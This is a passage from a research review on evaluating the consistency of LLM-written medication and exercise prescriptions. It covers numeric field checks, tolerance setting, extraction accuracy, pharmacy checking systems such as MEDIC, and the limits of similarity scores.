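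Splitting also causes extraction errors. When Bobkova and colleagues had an LLM process an instruction to take two capsules in the morning and evening, it recorded two capsules once a day, which reduced the daily total from four capsules to two. If the same mistake happened in only one of two outputs, the check would report a difference that was not in the text.

Converting a dose per kilogram to a total dose requires the patient's weight, which should come from the case description and not from the model's answer. For a 10-kilogram child, 100 mg per kilogram per day and 1,000 mg per day are the same dose. Conversion can also expose a contradiction within one answer, such as the one caused by Claude's misplaced decimal point in the meropenem answer. The hourly figure works out to 3,120–4,080 mg a day, about ten times the daily dose in the same answer, so a program would have caught the error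 without a second output.

Progressions are harder because there is no single value to extract. Suppose two 12-week programmes both begin at 50% of maximum heart rate, move to 60% and finish at 70%:

| Weeks | Programme C | Programme D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3–4 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 5–6 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 7–8 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 9–12 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

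A check of only the first and last weeks would find no difference. Lee's labels cover only weeks 1 to 4, when both programmes are in the low band. But in weeks 7 and 8, one patient is still doing low-intensity exercise while the other has moved up to moderate. To find this difference, the software has to list each schedule week by week and compare matching weeks.

Instructions such as "increase by 5% each week" are ambiguous too. Starting from 50%, four increases lead to 70% if the writer means percentage points, but to about 61% if each increase is 5% of the previous target. A program that assumes one reading could report a false mismatch or miss a real one, so it should send the instruction to a person.

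### Choosing tolerances

A tolerance should reflect the smallest difference that would change what a clinician does. A fixed number of percentage points makes sense for heart-rate targets. For doses, a percentage of the dose usually works better, because a 5 mg difference is trivial at 1,000 mg but dangerous at 5 mg. Drugs with a narrow gap between an effective dose and a harmful one need a tighter limit.

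One way to set the tolerance is to show clinicians pairs of plans that differ in a single number and ask whether they would treat the patient differently. They might compare 50% with 55%, then with 60%, then with 65%. The evaluator could set the tolerance just below the smallest difference at which a meaningful share of them say yes. Experts may still disagree, but judging one difference is a much narrower task than grading a whole programme.

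The evaluator also has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because the choice of tolerance can change them a great deal. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a system's accuracy at extracting dates from patients' documents rose by as much as 45 percentage points for some fields when dates up to a month apart counted as correct. A one-month tolerance may be acceptable for the start of a cancer treatment, but it would be useless for the time of the last dose of a painkiller.

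Tight tolerances and long lists of critical fields both produce false alarms. Suppose all 20 outputs for a patient are clinically equivalent, but the program wrongly reports a mismatch 2% of the time on each field. If the errors are independent, the chance that a pair fails on at least one of k fields is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

With four fields, the checks would raise false alarms on about 8% of the 190 pairs, or 15 pairs. With 20 fields, they would do so on 33%, or 63 pairs. At two minutes per pair, a clinician would spend half an hour reviewing false alarms in the first case and two hours in the second. Many false alarms are worth accepting if a missed difference could put someone in hospital, but reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start dismissing real warnings.

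The evaluator can review the same information with less work by putting the 20 extracted records in a table with one row per output, where an unusual dose will stand out in its column. The clinician then has at most 20 source passages to check instead of 190 pairs.

### Extraction accuracy

The checks depend on extracting the right numbers. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, which tested 15 models on medical reports in English, Dutch and Czech. The table gives the accuracy of the highest-ranked model for each type of report, along with the agreement between human annotators.

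| Number to extract | Model | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count of dividing cells in a melanoma | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Thickness of a melanoma | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Size of a sarcoma | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Number of strokes in the cerebellum | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The models did well when the report stated the number in a standard place. They did worse when they had to combine information from several passages, as counting strokes might require. An exercise programme can describe its intensity across a summary, a weekly schedule and a list of precautions, so extracting it may resemble the harder case. Model size made little difference, with models of 4 to 40 billion parameters averaging 0.77 over all fields and those with more than 150 billion averaging 0.78. Specialised medical models averaged 0.73.

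Results for drug doses are similar. In the cancer study, extraction accuracy was above 0.90 for doses and units, but dose accuracy was 0.870 on 14 documents from other hospitals. Fei and colleagues' best model produced a usable record for 93.4% of prescriptions, and every field was right in 93.0% of those records, so it got about 87% of all prescriptions completely right.

Fei and colleagues describe errors that would distort a dose comparison. Models read "250 g" as 250 tablets a day, and they often failed to convert weekly or monthly injections into daily quantities. The researchers added checks on units and extreme values, as well as a rule that flags any record whose total quantity is smaller than its daily quantity. These simple rules can catch a bad extraction before it causes a false alarm.

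Bobkova and colleagues compared two systems on 129 French dosing instructions. The first, a small language model with handwritten rules, got every field right in 85% of the instructions. The second, a 2024 LLM called Gemini 1.5 Flash that they had fine-tuned for the task, did so in 84%. Using the LLM only when the first system had low confidence raised this to 91%, because the two systems made different mistakes. Newer LLMs may do better, but the instructions were short, with a median of nine tokens.

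A single extraction error affects many comparisons when every output is compared with every other. At 91% accuracy, about two of a patient's 20 records would contain a mistake, and those two records appear in 37 of the 190 pairs. Not all 37 verdicts would be wrong, since the mistake might be in an unimportant field or fall within the tolerance, but a reviewer should check the unusual records before concluding that the model was inconsistent.

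Extraction is much harder from text written by patients. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) used F1, which balances missed items against false ones and has a maximum of 1, to measure extraction from patients' posts about their medication. The models scored between 0.188 and 0.476 for how long a side effect lasted, and between 0.125 and 0.750 for how often it occurred. Patients tend to describe duration and frequency without numbers. LLM-written prescriptions are tidier, but they also contain phrases without numbers, such as "light effort", that are hard to extract.

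Very high accuracy figures also deserve some suspicion. Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do numbers matter?* that several studies with accuracy above 90% used small datasets or easy tasks, such as sentences with only one number. None of the accuracy figures above comes from LLM-written prescriptions, so an evaluator would need to check a sample of extractions by hand before trusting the verdicts.

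### Checks in a pharmacy

The closest thing to this procedure in real use is MEDIC, which Pais and colleagues built and tested at Amazon Pharmacy. When a prescription arrives, a technician retypes the doctor's directions in a standard form, and a pharmacist then checks them. One part of MEDIC suggests wording to the technician, and another compares the doctor's version with the typed one.

Handwritten rules first clean up abbreviations and typing errors in both versions. A small language model then extracts the verb, dose, route, frequency and any additional information. The program standardises these components using a medication catalogue and compares them one at a time. It flags the pair if any component differs, which applies the strict pass rule to short texts.

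Pais and colleagues tested this on past errors that pharmacists had sent back for correction, and MEDIC flagged 95.1% of them. Every case in the test was an error, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. Performance in live use also differed from this figure, which the researchers attributed to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data. Earlier, the extraction step had made only six mistakes among 160,484 components, but the researchers had generated those test directions synthetically, in the same way as most of the training data.

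Pais and colleagues also trained a rival model on 1.5 million pairs of directions. It scored slightly higher than MEDIC on BLEU and METEOR, which measure text overlap. But when people reviewed 1,200 suggestions from each system, the rival had 1.51 times as many errors that a pharmacist would have had to catch (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). These metrics don't use embeddings, but they have the same weakness. The researchers note that the score can stay high when a model confuses "every 4 hours" with "every 12 hours".

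MEDIC's advantage came from making no suggestion when the frequency was missing, when it found several values for one component, or when a component conflicted with the catalogue. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC did make a suggestion, the rival system made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. On the rest, the rival still made suggestions, which were often wrong. This is good evidence for treating a missing value as a separate result. For errors in dose or frequency alone, however, the overall difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

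After Amazon Pharmacy introduced MEDIC, the number of errors in directions that pharmacists caught before they reached patients fell by 33%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed, and MEDIC's suggestions may have helped more than its flags. The comparison also counted only the errors pharmacists caught, not harm to patients.

MEDIC covers only directions with a single dose and frequency, which make up more than 98% of the pharmacy's directions, so it avoids most of the hard cases described above. Even "One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime" was too complex to include. A 12-week exercise programme, with several kinds of exercise that change over time, would be far more complex than anything the researchers tested.

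More recent work on prescriptions has focused on LLMs as reviewers. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) combined LLM screening with physician review. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, which tests a similar arrangement, their combination detected significantly more medication errors than either the LLM or the physician alone. This supports sending flagged cases to a person, but it doesn't test numeric comparison.

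### Yes-or-no rubrics for exercise

For exercise prescriptions, the nearest equivalent is a rubric of yes-or-no questions. Lee describes one that Lai and colleagues developed from the ACSM guidelines and published in 2026 as *An AI-assisted adaptive boolean rubric for exercise prescription evaluation*. The ICC between raters was 0.83, higher than with conventional rating scales, and scoring took 63% less time.

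That is far above the 0.139 that Choi and colleagues found with five-point ratings. The two studies used different prescriptions and different experts, so the change of format may not explain the whole gap. It should still help, because experts can disagree about whether a programme deserves a 3 or a 4 for specificity and still agree that it states a heart-rate target. In Zaleski's study, two raters agreed perfectly on which kinds of information each answer contained.

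A yes-or-no rubric works as a numeric check only if its questions contain the limits. Plans that prescribe 50% and 70% of maximum heart rate both get a yes to "Does the plan state an aerobic intensity?", but only the 50% plan gets a yes to "Is the intensity below 64% of maximum heart rate?" Raters can agree on the answers to either question, so their agreement does not show that the rubric contains the right ones.

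### No test of the full pairing

No published study appears to have applied similarity scores and numeric checks to the same pairs of outputs and compared the results with expert judgements of clinical equivalence or with patient outcomes. Lee came close by computing similarity and intensity labels for the same programmes, but did not combine them into a verdict or ask experts which pairs were equivalent. In *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions*, three specialists scored each prescription's frequency, intensity, time and other fields from 0 to 10 against guidelines, but did not judge whether two prescriptions matched.

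*CaresAI at CT-DEB'26* (Hamnett, Igwezeke and colleagues, 2026) combined embeddings of clinical trial descriptions with categorical fields, such as trial phase, to predict which trials would have a raised rate of dosing errors. Its best models reached an AUROC between 0.821 and 0.853. But the final models left out continuous numbers, and they estimated a trial's risk rather than finding a wrong dose in a text.

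The case for combining similarity scores with numeric checks therefore rests on evidence about each method separately. A study of the combination would need pairs of real LLM outputs that clinicians had judged to be clinically equivalent or not, without seeing the scores. It would compare similarity alone, numeric checks alone, and both together, and count false alarms as well as missed differences.

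### What numeric checks miss

A numeric check can pass two prescriptions for different drugs. "40 mg of prednisolone once a day" and "40 mg of furosemide once a day" have the same value, unit and period, but prednisolone is a steroid and furosemide removes excess fluid. The drug's name therefore has to be a critical field too, and the program needs a catalogue to match brand names with generic names.

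Words around a number can also reverse its meaning. "Stop if your heart rate goes above 120" and "stop if your heart rate goes below 120" contain the same number and unit. Mahendra and colleagues list expressions such as "less than" and "about" among the forms that numbers take in clinical text. The record needs fields for these expressions and for conditions such as "only if the pain returns".

Warnings often have no number. If one plan tells the woman to stop when she has chest pain and the other doesn't, all four FITT fields can still match. The evaluator can add a yes-or-no field for each warning, but only for warnings that somebody thought to list, and rubrics have the same limitation. Comparing two outputs also can't reveal a wrong dose that they agree on. Only a check against the clinical limit can detect the error, and only if the limit is right for that patient.

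Similarity scores can help find differences that the field checks don't cover. If one output omits a whole section of safety advice or answers a different question, its embedding may move away from the others even though every listed field matches. The tests on hospital discharge summaries give this some support, but a single missing sentence in a long programme might not shift the embedding noticeably. A low score is therefore a reason for someone to read the pair, but a failed field check should stand even when the score is high.

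Similarity can also help with extraction. To recognise that different abbreviations all mean "tablet", one of Bobkova and colleagues' systems embeds the words and finds the closest entry in a standard medical vocabulary by cosine similarity. Once the units have the same name, comparing the doses is ordinary arithmetic.
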